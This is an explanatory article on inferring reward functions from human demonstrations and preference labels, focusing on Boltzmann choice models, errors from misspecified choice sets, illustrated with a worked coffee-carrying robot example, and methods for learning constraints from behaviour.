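# Learning a reward from noisy or constrained human choices

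## How a reward is inferred from a person's choices

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to work out what a person wants from what they do. In reinforcement learning, a program learns through trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so somebody has to define the reward first. This is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is hard. In reward learning, people instead act or answer questions, and the program searches for a reward that would explain their actions or answers.

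A reward function assigns each outcome or course of behaviour a number that represents how much the person wants it. A course of behaviour is usually a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete movement of a robot arm. A trajectory that a person performs to show what they want is called a demonstration. A person can also choose which of two items they prefer, and the recorded choice is called a preference label.

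Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it works backwards from behaviour to reward. It assumes that the person acts approximately optimally, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) state in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Inferring a reward is harder than copying the behaviour, but the reward also applies to situations that nobody demonstrated. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

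Preference learning starts from labels instead, and suits tasks that people can recognise but not perform, such as moving a robot that has many joints and is shaped very differently from a human. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. A neural network, called a reward model, then learned to predict the answers by scoring the clips.

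Both methods infer the reward in the same way. The option a person chooses from those available is evidence about the reward, given an assumption about how people choose.

### The Boltzmann model and the Bayesian update

The strictest such assumption is that the person always takes the best option. Under it a single slip would rule out the true reward for good, so most methods use something softer. In the Boltzmann model, a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. For an option c from a choice set C and a reward function r,

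P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks higher-reward options. At β = 0 every option has the same chance, and as β grows without limit the person stops making errors.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for this formula. Suppose a learner knows only that the person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best. The maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes the least beyond this, is the Boltzmann model, and a wider margin means a lower β. Economists reached the same formula through discrete choice models. In these models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person makes no mistakes and takes the option with the highest total of reward plus a shock that only they can observe. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution,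 a standard choice for modelling maxima, the choice probabilities match the Boltzmann model exactly, with β equal to one divided by the scale of the shocks. The randomness in the formula can therefore represent either human error or the observer's ignorance.

Getting from a choice back to a reward takes Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before any data, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that reward:

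P(r | c, C) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r).

Rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior. With several choices, the learner multiplies in one such factor for each, provided the choices are independent given the reward. The options the person passed over enter each factor through the sum in its denominator, so the same choice can be strong or weak evidence depending on the alternatives.

### A robot that carries coffee

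An example adapted from Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, puts numbers on this. A person steers an assistive robot arm with a joystick, to teach it how to carry a cup of coffee. Suppose the options are to spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the cup. The learner considers two candidate rewards: "upright", which is minus the fraction spilled, and "spill", which is plus the fraction spilled. Both have a prior of one half, and β is 5. If all five options are open, the Boltzmann model gives these probabilities:

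| Coffee spilled | Probability under "upright" | Probability under "spill" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7149 | 0.0048 |
| 25% | 0.2048 | 0.0168 |
| 50% | 0.0587 | 0.0587 |
| 75% | 0.0168 | 0.2048 |
| 100% | 0.0048 | 0.7149 |

The person spills 75%. The posterior probability of "upright" is then 0.0168 / (0.0168 + 0.2048), or 7.6%, and the learner assigns the other 92.4% to the person wanting coffee on the table.

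Changing β would not fix the inference, because the ratio between the two likelihoods is exp(β/2), which exceeds 1 for any positive β. Jonnavittula and Losey make the same point about their own version of the case. More data of the same kind would make the inference worse, since a second 75% spill would lower the probability of "upright" to 0.7%. The arithmetic is correct, because someone who wanted the cup level and could have kept it level would spill this much about once in sixty attempts. The problem, if there is one, is the premise that all five options were open, which is false for a person who cannot control the joystick well enough to spill less than 75%.

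### Two options: the Bradley-Terry model

Now let the same person watch two recordings, one with 25% of the coffee spilled and one with 75%, and say which they prefer. The choice set has two members, so the denominator has two terms:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise preference, which dates from 1952 and underlies most reward models. Dividing through by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))), so only the difference in reward matters. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

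With β at 5, a person who wants the cup upright chooses the 25% recording with probability 0.92, and a person who wants a spill chooses it with probability 0.08. A label favoring the 25% recording would by itself raise the probability of "upright" from 50% to 92%. After the demonstration, the same label raises it from 7.6% to exactly 50%, because the two likelihood ratios cancel.

Few large systems carry out the full Bayesian update. Christiano and colleagues trained their networks to make the Bradley-Terry probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, which yields a best-fitting reward but no posterior. Jeon and colleagues note that the exact Bayesian calculation is often intractable, so researchers either approximate it or use the best-fitting reward.

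### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as one kind of evidence

Jeon and colleagues extended the idea beyond labels and demonstrations with a scheme called reward-rational implicit choice. To treat behaviour as evidence about the reward, the designer specifies a choice set and a grounding function, which maps each option to a trajectory (or a distribution over trajectories). This mapping is needed because a push or a button press has no reward of its own. The Boltzmann model and Bayes' rule then apply unchanged.

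| Behaviour | Options in the choice set | Trajectory that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the arm | The robot's own trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Pressing the button, or leaving the robot alone | Standing still from that moment on, or the robot's own trajectory |

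Corrections take the most work to interpret. Suppose the arm is halfway across the table and the person nudges the cup towards level. The learner computes a new trajectory that keeps the original start and end, passes through the nudged position, and otherwise stays as close to the original as possible. It then compares that trajectory with those that other nudges would have produced.

A correction takes less computation to model if the choice set holds only the old trajectory and the improved one, which makes it an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trains on corrections this way, and similarly treats demonstrations as preferences for the demonstrated trajectory over random behaviour. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also uses the moment at which the person intervenes, by constructing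 comparisons among the robot's behaviours leading up to it.

How much a piece of feedback narrows down the reward depends on its type. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies the limit of very large β, where each choice becomes a set of inequalities requiring the chosen trajectory to have at least as much reward as every alternative. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards, because one demonstration implies many inequalities and one comparison implies only one. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed down the reward more than demonstrations, because they can establish an ordering across the whole space of trajectories.

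Strict inequalities can rule out every candidate reward, though. In the coffee example, a 75% spill is not the best of the five options under either candidate, so a learner that required perfect choices would have to reject both.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that using one formula for every kind of feedback also carries a risk. A comparison shows the person both options explicitly, but the choice set behind a demonstration or a correction is implicit. The learner has to guess it, and a bad guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward.

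### Free, constrained and reward-independent choices

All of this assumes that the reward guided the person's choice and that the person chose from the options on the learner's list. Either assumption can fail, so it is useful to sort choices into three feedback regimes by what they depend on. The regime names are not established terms, but the cases are familiar from the literature.

In the free regime, the choice depends on the reward and on all the assumed options. The 7.6% above was calculated for this regime. A person in this regime can still make mistakes, because β may be low.

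In the constrained regime, the choice still depends on the reward, but the person chose from a smaller set of options than the learner assumes. The limit may be physical, as with the joystick, or a matter of attention. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the plain, cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

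In the reward-independent regime, the choice comes from human-only noise, which is variation due to the person or to how the question was asked, and is unrelated to the reward. The probability of the choice is then the same under every candidate reward, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and the posterior should equal the prior. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens in the preference labels that developers use to train language models. Survey researchers have long known that people give answers without holding an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and they call such answers non-attitudes. Similarly, an annotator may have no preference about a routine greeting but still have to rate it. Such noise need not be random, since someone who always clicks the left-hand option gives predictable answers that carry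 no information about what they want.

The regimes also separate two kinds of error that look identical in a single wrong label. Errors in the Boltzmann model still depend on the reward, and they get rarer as the gap between the options widens, so their frequency gives information about the size of the gap. With β at 5, a person who wants the cup upright picks the worse of two recordings 22% of the time when the spills differ by 25 percentage points, 8% of the time when they differ by 50 points, and 0.7% of the time when one cup is full and the other is empty.

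Unlike the errors in the Boltzmann model, slips of the finger don't become rarer as the difference in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to allow for such errors by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. On average, half of those random answers are wrong, so the predicted error rate never falls below 5%, and the rate for the full-against-empty comparison rises from 0.7% to 5.6%. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, simulates the two kinds of error with separate teachers. One chooses by the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and never slips. Another picks the better option every time, and the simulation then flips 10% of its answers.

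Separating the reward from the noise is harder with real people. If a person's labels on a pair of recordings split evenly, the person may find the recordings equally good, which is a fact about the reward, or may not be watching them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may well have a weak preference worth training on. They object that random utility models, which include the Boltzmann model, do not distinguish this annotator from one with no preference.

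A single data set can mix all three regimes. Under the 10% assumption, labels are already a mix of free answers and answers that don't depend on the reward. The coffee drinker might demonstrate with an awkward joystick, label the first few recordings carefully, and then click through the last twenty pairs just to finish. If the learner doesn't know which regime a choice came from, it has to assign probabilities to the regimes as well as the rewards.

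## When the person had fewer options than the learner assumes

Suppose the person in the coffee example controls the joystick so poorly that they can only choose between the 75% and 100% spills. With two options, the Bradley-Terry formula applies. A person who wants the cup upright picks the 75% spill with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.25)) = 0.777, and a person who wants a spill picks it with probability 0.223. With equal priors, the posterior probability of "upright" is 77.7%, instead of the 7.6% that came from assuming all five options were available.

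Only the list of options has changed; the observation, the prior and β are the same as before. More data makes the two learners disagree further. A second 75% spill lowers the probability of "upright" to 0.7% for the learner with five options and raises it to 92.4% for the learner with the correct list. Freedman and colleagues use the term "choice set misspecification" for this kind of mistake about which options the person had.

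### Impossible, too difficult or never noticed

Some options are physically impossible. In one of Jonnavittula and Losey's tasks, moving the robot arm across the table also rotated the arm, so the cup tipped whether or not the person wanted it to. A designer can often work out such limits in advance by studying the machine, and the limits are the same for every user.

Other options are possible but beyond the person's skill. An expert might be able to keep the cup level with a joystick when a beginner can't. This limit varies from person to person and changes with practice. It also isn't sharp, since a beginner may occasionally keep the spill to 50%, whereas a choice set either contains an option or doesn't.

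People also miss options they could easily have taken, like the shopper who never saw the plain pack of peanuts. If the shopper noticed only the flashy pack, the true choice set has one member, which has probability 1 under every reward, so the purchase is no evidence of what the shopper likes. Unnoticed options are especially difficult for a learner because the feature that attracts attention may be the one whose value the learner is estimating. In this example, packaging affected the purchase even if the shopper doesn't care about packaging.

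People can overlook features as well as whole options. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that demonstrations alone cannot show whether a person deliberately gave a feature low priority or didn't attend to it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, makes a similar point about preference labels, where both options are visible. If a large difference in value between two items is hard to see, labels can split evenly between them, and the Bradley-Terry model then infers a small difference in reward.

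There may be no reward, even a wrong one, that a learner can infer to reproduce what an inattentive person does. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simple driving example, in which inverse reinforcement learning was applied to 100 simulated trajectories from a driver with limited attention. The learner had the true reward and could add any auxiliary reward it inferred, but it still could not capture how the driver behaved.

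### How large the error gets across many people

Economists face the same problem when they study markets. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) gives the examples of computer buyers who cannot have known about every model on sale and electricity customers who may never have considered leaving their current supplier.

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, used simulations to measure the error that comes from assuming people had options they lacked. A thousand simulated consumers each made ten choices from up to five products, and the true weight they put on a product attribute was 2. The analyst always assumed that everyone could choose from all five products. When this was true, the average estimate was off by only 0.005. The estimate was too low by 0.22 when 10% of consumers were missing one product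 at random, and by 0.72 when half of them were. The largest error, 1.14, came when 30% of consumers had only two products to choose from.

The estimates fall because a consumer who never had access to a good product looks like one who rejected it, and so seems to care little about quality. The error grows with the probability that the person would have chosen one of the wrongly included options. In another set of simulations, 10% of consumers did not have access to their favourite product. The estimate was too low by between 0.35 and 0.74, and the error was larger when the favourite was preferred to the second choice by a wider margin.

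In all of these simulations, the estimated weight shrank but stayed positive. In the coffee example, however, the learner gets the sign wrong because the joystick removes the options that someone who wants the cup upright would have chosen.

Leaving out options that the person did have is less harmful in this setting. Under the Boltzmann model, the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on the other options available, so an analyst with enough data can estimate the reward from a subset of the true options. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, showed that the survey had stated this too generally. The analyst must build the subset in a way that doesn't depend on which of its members the person chose, or correct for that dependence. The survey's own *Correction* (2022) acknowledged the mistake and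 tightened the definition.

### Five classes of mistake

Freedman and colleagues classify a learner's mistakes about the person's options by two properties. The first is how the learner's list differs from the person's true set. The list can leave out some of the person's options (1), include extra ones (2), or do both while still sharing some options with the true set (3). The second property is where the option with the highest true reward across both sets appears. The letter A means it is in both sets, and B means it is only on the learner's list. There is no class B1, because in case 1 every option on the learner's list was also open to the person.

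The experiments tested the classes in four 20-by-20 gridworlds. An agent started in the upper-left corner and had 35 steps to reach a goal in the lower-right corner. Some squares contained lava. The reward depended on the lava encountered, whether the agent reached the goal, and the number of steps taken. The learner knew the weight on the goal and had to infer the other two weights.

The experiment used six random pairs of true and assumed choice sets for each class and grid, for a total of 24 cases per class. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration in the true set. The learner then performed the Bayesian update once with the true set and once with the assumed set.

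The experiment compared the two posteriors by their entropy, which measures how spread out a posterior is, and by regret. The entropy change is the entropy of the correct posterior minus that of the mistaken one, so a positive value means the mistake made the learner overconfident. Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the mistaken posterior instead of the correct one. It can be negative, because a mistake sometimes makes the learner more confident in the truth.

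| Class | Learner's list | Best option open to the person? | Entropy change | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | Mean +0.256 | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | Mean −0.256 | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partial overlap | Yes | Positive median | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | No | Negative median | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partial overlap | No | Range overlaps all the others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most of these mistakes did not change what the learner did. Class B3 stands out because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. That one case out of 24 contributes about half of the class's mean of 2.059. The mean is therefore good evidence that this kind of mistake can lead to very high regret, but a poor estimate of the typical regret.

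### How a learner can infer the opposite of the truth

The constrained coffee example belongs to class B2 because the learner's list contains the spills the person could manage, plus three better ones they couldn't. If the person had any choice, a list that contains everything they could do must also contain something worse than what they chose. This list contains the 100% spill, and the person's avoiding it counts slightly in favor of "upright".

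Now suppose the designer didn't consider that someone might tip out the whole cup, and lists only 0, 25, 50 and 75%, which is class B3. The person's choice becomes the worst option on the list, and the probability of "upright" falls from 7.6% to 2.3%.

Freedman and colleagues show the same thing in a gridworld. The person had only two routes available, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. One learner considered both routes along with some better ones. It correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but also that they liked long trips. Another learner didn't consider the worse route. The chosen route was the longest it considered and had the most lava, so it inferred that the person wanted as long a trip and as much lava as possible.

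A mistake in the list is much easier to catch when the person does something that isn't on it. The learner has given that choice zero probability under every reward, so it can tell that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the learner then switch to some safe default behaviour. Jonnavittula and Losey note that it is trivial to add the observed choice to the list instead. This can backfire if the rest of the list stays the same. A learner whose list stops at 50% would see the 75% spill, add it, and end up with the four-option list above. It would then treat the choice as strong evidence for "spill", when it should have treated it as a sign that its list was wrong.

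Freedman and colleagues also built a fifth gridworld around a plausible human limitation, because the random choice sets in their gridworld experiment don't represent any particular one. People may take "goal" to mean the place where a route has to end, but the learner treats it as one feature among several. The simulated person therefore considered only routes that ended at the goal, and gave a long demonstration that went through lava. The learner assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The posterior was underconfident, with an entropy change of −0.614, and the regret was 0.666, about three times the mean for class B2. This is a single constructed case, but the two choice sets differed by only one trajectory.

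### When the mistakes cancel out

Freedman and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions a wrong choice set does no harm on average. Let H be the person's true choice set and L the learner's list. Write R(C, c) for the true reward that the learner earns if it assumes the set C, observes the choice c and acts on what it infers. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The pair of sets comes from a symmetric distribution, so that a person with set H facing a learner with list L is exactly as likely as a person with set L facing a learner with list H.
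- The person would make the same choice c from either set.

The learner's prior and β also stay fixed. The regret for a given pair is R(H, c) − R(L, c). If we swap the two sets, the choice is still c, so the regret changes sign. The two situations are equally likely, so their regrets cancel and the expected regret is zero. The same proof works for the entropy change.

The second condition holds whenever the best option is in both sets, because the person takes it either way. It covers classes A1 and A2, and swapping the sets turns each into the other. This explains why their results are exact mirror images, so the +0.256 and −0.256 are one finding. The theorem also covers A3, which turns into itself, and the measured mean regret of −0.001 is consistent with this. By the same argument, the entropy change in A3 should be centred on zero, so the positive median may be due to chance, with only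 24 cases. The proof fails for the B classes because swapping the sets there would give the person access to the best option, and they would take it.

The symmetry condition is hard to meet in practice. A learner that assumes people can do anything always errs in the same direction, so its errors don't cancel out. The theorem also does not cover individual users, and one user may lose as much as another gains.

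### The case for a smaller list

Jonnavittula and Losey argue that since a robot will inevitably get the choice set wrong, it should err towards underestimating what the person can do. Their analysis assumes that the person always takes the best option available (β is infinite), that the robot's estimate of the choice set includes the option the person chose, and that no two trajectories have the same reward. Every likelihood is then 1 or 0, so each observation either rules out a candidate reward or keeps it.

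The coffee example shows this if we add a third candidate, "three-quarters", for a person who wants exactly 75% of the cup spilled. The person again spills 75%.

| Spills on the learner's list | Surviving rewards | Entropy of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| All five | "Three-quarters" | 0 bits |
| 75% and 100% (correct) | "Upright" and "three-quarters" | 1 bit |
| 75% only | All three | 1.58 bits |

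This matches their first three propositions. A learner that overestimates the choice set is more confident than one that knows the true set, and a learner that underestimates it is less confident. In the worst case, overestimating leads to complete certainty in the wrong reward. The worst case for underestimating is that the learner learns nothing and keeps its prior. (The claim about confidence also needs the prior to be fairly even, because ruling out a reward that had 90% of the prior can leave the learner less certain than before.)

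Their fourth proposition concerns a learner that waits for the person to demonstrate every available option. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and there are n options, the person picks the worst with probability at most 1 / (exp(β) + n − 1) in each demonstration. With two options (tilting the mug or flipping it over) and β at 5, the learner has at most a 29% chance of seeing the flip within 50 demonstrations.

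That number depends on the person losing a full unit of reward for flipping the mug. In the version used here, the 75% and 100% spills differ by only a quarter of a unit, and ten demonstrations would include both 92% of the time. But a real robot arm can follow an enormous number of trajectories. With 1,000 options and β at 5, the chance of seeing the worst option within 50 demonstrations is at most 4.3%.

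Instead of waiting, Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm generates a list from what the person did. It starts with the demonstrations and adds alternatives that the person could probably have produced:

- **Noisy** alternatives bend the demonstrated trajectory slightly, as if the person had made small slips on the joystick.
- **Sparse** alternatives stay close to the demonstration but use fewer joystick commands, as if the person had put in less effort.
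- **Consistent** alternatives also stay close to it, but hold the joystick steadier instead of constantly adjusting it.

The learner then applies the usual Bayesian update with this list. If the clumsier versions spill more coffee than the demonstration, the person seems to have been trying to keep the cup level.

The algorithm's weakness, as Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge, is that it treats the demonstrations as the limit of what the person can do. Someone with full control who wants a spill, and whose choices follow the Boltzmann model, would stop at 75% in about one attempt in five. The algorithm would compare that demonstration only with a clumsier version that empties the cup, so it would give "upright" a probability of 77.7% even though the person wanted a spill. A different choice would have produced a different list of options, which is the kind of dependence Guevara warns about.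 However, the algorithm pools all of a person's demonstrations into one list, so a second demonstration that spilled everything would bring "upright" back to 50%.

### Tests with simulated and real users

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the algorithm on simulated people with various limitations. One could see only a short distance while steering around lava. Two others, one balancing a pole and the other landing a spacecraft, could change their input only every so often. The last had to get three race cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. Across these environments, a standard learner that assumed people could do anything was more confident than an ideal learner that was given the true choice set. The new algorithm and a simpler version that used only noisy alternatives were both less confident than the ideal learner.

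Ten students then taught a robot arm with seven joints using a joystick with two axes. The three tasks were dropping trash in a bin behind an obstacle, stacking a marker while the system added noise to the arm's motion, and carrying the coffee. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The standard learner reproduced the flawed demonstrations. The new algorithm estimated the reward more accurately than both alternatives and had lower regret, and the students rated it higher in a survey (p < 0.01).

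Ten students is a small sample, and the design favored the new algorithm. Every task prevented people from demonstrating what they wanted, so a learner that assumed they could do anything was bound to be wrong. An algorithm that looks for hidden intentions would be most likely to go wrong when people can do exactly what they want, and the study didn't test that case.

### Why the two papers give opposite advice

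Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large list of options the person might have had, while Jonnavittula and Losey suggest a small one. In Freedman and colleagues' gridworlds, lists that were too large tended to make the learner underconfident, but Jonnavittula and Losey prove that such lists make it overconfident.

Much of the disagreement about confidence comes from β being infinite in the proof and finite in the gridworld learner. The table below uses the two original candidate rewards, with β set to 5. The person can spill only 75% or 100%, and spills 75%.

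| Spills on the learner's list | Probability of "upright" | Entropy of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 75, 100% (correct) | 77.7% | 0.77 bits |
| 50, 75, 100% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 25, 50, 75, 100% | 22.3% | 0.77 bits |
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 7.6% | 0.39 bits |
| 0, 25, 50, 75% | 2.3% | 0.16 bits |

The learner with all five options is overconfident, as Jonnavittula and Losey would predict, but the learner that wrongly adds only the 50% spill is underconfident, as in the gridworlds. When β is infinite, a longer list can only rule out more rewards. When β is finite, a longer list lowers the probability of the observed choice under every reward, and Bayes' rule cancels the part of that drop that all the rewards share. The remaining differences can move the posterior towards even odds or away from them. Here each better option added to the list makes "upright" less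 likely, so as the list grows the learner becomes completely uncertain and then confident in the wrong answer.

Entropy is also a poor measure of harm, because the list that starts at 25% produces the same entropy as the correct list but reverses the probabilities of the two rewards.

The two papers also judge success differently. Jonnavittula and Losey compare worst cases. Their guarantee that a learner with a small list of options will at worst learn nothing depends on people never making mistakes. Suppose all five spills are available, and a person who wants the cup upright slips and spills 25%. The learner with the full list gives "upright" a probability of 92.4%. One whose list contains only 0 and 25% gives it 22.3%, even though the person could have done everything on that list. Such errors would average out over many demonstrations, but a robot may only get a few.

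Freedman and colleagues look at averages instead. They favor a large list partly because regret tended to be negative in class A2, where the list is too large and the best option was open to the person. The benefit was tiny, with a mean regret of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Their stronger argument is that a large list makes the disasters of class B3 less likely.

Whether the person could choose the best option on the learner's list probably matters most. If they could, the extra options on the list do little damage. If they couldn't, as in every task that Jonnavittula and Losey set, the learner is in class B2, where Freedman and colleagues also found positive regret on average.

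So the two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. Both lead to lists that include options worse than what the person did. A very large list contains them automatically, and Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm is designed to generate them. The conflict is over options better than what the person did. For those, whether this particular person could have taken them matters more than the length of the list. A designer who doesn't know this has to estimate it from what is known about the person or from their behaviour.

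### People make the same mistake

Humans also tend to ignore the choice set when they interpret each other's choices. *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* (Hu, Moon and VanEpps, 2026) reports six preregistered experiments with 10,092 US adults. In the first, as described by Chicago Booth, Hu's business school, participants read about ordering a side dish from a menu of two or six. They either chose a dish and rated how much they liked it, or saw what someone else had chosen and predicted how much that person would like it.

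People who chose from six options liked their choice more than people who chose from two, which makes sense because a larger menu is more likely to include something they love. When people judged someone else's choice, they underestimated this effect. *Choice Context Matters* (Misbach, 2026), a Vanderbilt University news article, reports that they treated a choice from two options much the same as a choice from six.

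The neglect seems to come from inattention, because it weakened when participants considered several menu sizes at once, when the experimenters described the decision as ranking instead of choosing, and when participants had to recall the menu size before answering. Even young children can take alternatives into account when the alternatives are easy to see. *The Child as Econometrician* describes an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. The children then picked the toy they thought the puppet liked, and did this twice with different objects. On average, they picked the kind the puppet had taken 0.96 times out of 2 when the box held nothing else, and 1.67 times when that kind made up 18% of the box, so that the puppet had passed over many alternatives.

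## Inferring the missing options and constraints from behaviour

A learner that doesn't know which options a person had can try to work them out from what the person did. This is easiest when the learner already knows the reward. If someone wants to keep a cup of coffee level but spills three quarters of it every time, they probably can't do any better.

### Finding constraints when the reward is known

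Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The learner starts with the person's reward, some demonstrations and a deliberately broad list of what the person could have done. It then searches for constraints, which are states, actions or features the person had to avoid, and removes from the list every trajectory that violates one.

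The person's choices follow the Boltzmann model. The probability of N independent demonstrations c₁ to c_N from a choice set C is therefore

P(c₁, …, c_N | r, C) = exp(β · Σ r(cᵢ)) / Z(C)^N,

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over every option in C. Removing an option that the person never took leaves the numerator alone and makes Z smaller. If the option had probability p, Z shrinks by a factor of 1 − p, and each demonstration becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. The best option to remove is therefore the one the person should have taken most often but never did.

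Taken to its limit, this would remove everything the person didn't do. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time, always the one with the largest p, and stop when the next would do little to reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted and observed distributions. This divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. Each added constraint lowers it by −ln(1 − p), so at their threshold of 0.1, the algorithm ignores any constraint that would rule out less than about 9.5% of the behaviour it currently predicts.

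Suppose that in the coffee example the reward is fixed at "upright", β is fixed at 5, and the person gives ten demonstrations. Eight spill 75% of the cup and two spill all of it. The learner starts with all five options.

| Step | Spill removed | Its probability before removal | Gain | Probability of a 75% spill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | – | – | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 71.5% | 1.25 | 5.9% |
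| 2 | 25% | 71.8% | 1.27 | 20.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 73.1% | 1.31 | 77.7% |

The algorithm has to stop there because the person used both of the remaining options. It has found the correct choice set.

The algorithm does worse if all the demonstrations happen to spill exactly 75%. Removing the 100% spill would then gain 0.25, so the algorithm would wrongly infer that the person can't empty the cup. A person who can spill only 75% or 100% would spill 75% every time in 47% of sets of three demonstrations and 8% of sets of ten. The threshold can't prevent this error, because the gain is the same for three identical demonstrations as for three hundred, even though three hundred would be far better evidence.

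In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, Scobee and Sastry found that false constraints were more common with fewer demonstrations and with lower thresholds. The algorithm also missed a real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so the demonstrations would hardly ever have included that move even without the ban.

In a grid, a single constraint can rule out many trajectories, and different constraints can rule out some of the same ones. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, but the greedy search is guaranteed to achieve a minimum fraction of the best result. After three steps, for example, it has ruled out trajectories with at least 70% of the total probability that the best three constraints would rule out.

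The algorithm also worked reasonably well on real people. Sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor, which the learner divided into one-foot squares. The learner found an obstacle in the middle of the room. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, though the squares it did mark made those unlikely to be visited, and it wrongly marked three clear squares. It treated the reward as known, but had first inferred it from people crossing the room without the obstacle. This design is useful where it's possible, because the first set of walks gives the reward and the second gives the constraint.

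The algorithm can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If a beginner with the joystick keeps the spill to 50% even once, the algorithm can never remove that option. With the 0 and 25% options removed, it would predict that the person spills 50% on 73% of attempts. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and suggest softening the requirement.

A learner that has found a constraint must also decide whether to obey it. Scobee and Sastry use the word "constraint" for both things that are impossible and things that are forbidden. Their examples are a car that can't accelerate faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine and can't exceed 100 km/h because of the law. A robot with a better engine should ignore the first limit and obey the second, but the demonstrations look the same in both cases. A coffee-carrying robot that treated the user's poor joystick control as a rule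 would spill three quarters of the cup.

### Learning the constraint and the policy in turns

The greedy search needs a finite list of states and actions and a model of how the environment responds to them. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, dropped both requirements. They replaced the list of constraints with a neural network that scores each state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). The learner still knows the reward, and training alternates between two steps:

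1. In the policy step, reinforcement learning finds a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as it can while avoiding states and actions with low scores.
2. In the constraint step, the network raises the scores of what the demonstrator did and lowers the scores of what the policy did.

Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but in the real world there is a lion on it. The simulator contains no lion, so the first policy crosses the lower bridge. The demonstrator never does, so the lower bridge's score falls, and the next policy takes the upper one. This policy behaves like the demonstrator, so the two halves of the constraint step cancel out. A further term in the training objective pushes all the scores towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

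Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is now the general name for these methods. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes versions for random environments, small data sets and several demonstrators. Some of these use soft constraints, which limit the average cost of a policy but allow an occasional violation. For a beginner who sometimes exceeds their usual limit, a soft constraint is a better fit than a strict choice set.

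The alternation requires the policy to break the true constraint before the learner can discover it, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid real violations by simulating them with a learned model. Their main method assumes a known reward, though they also consider an unknown one.

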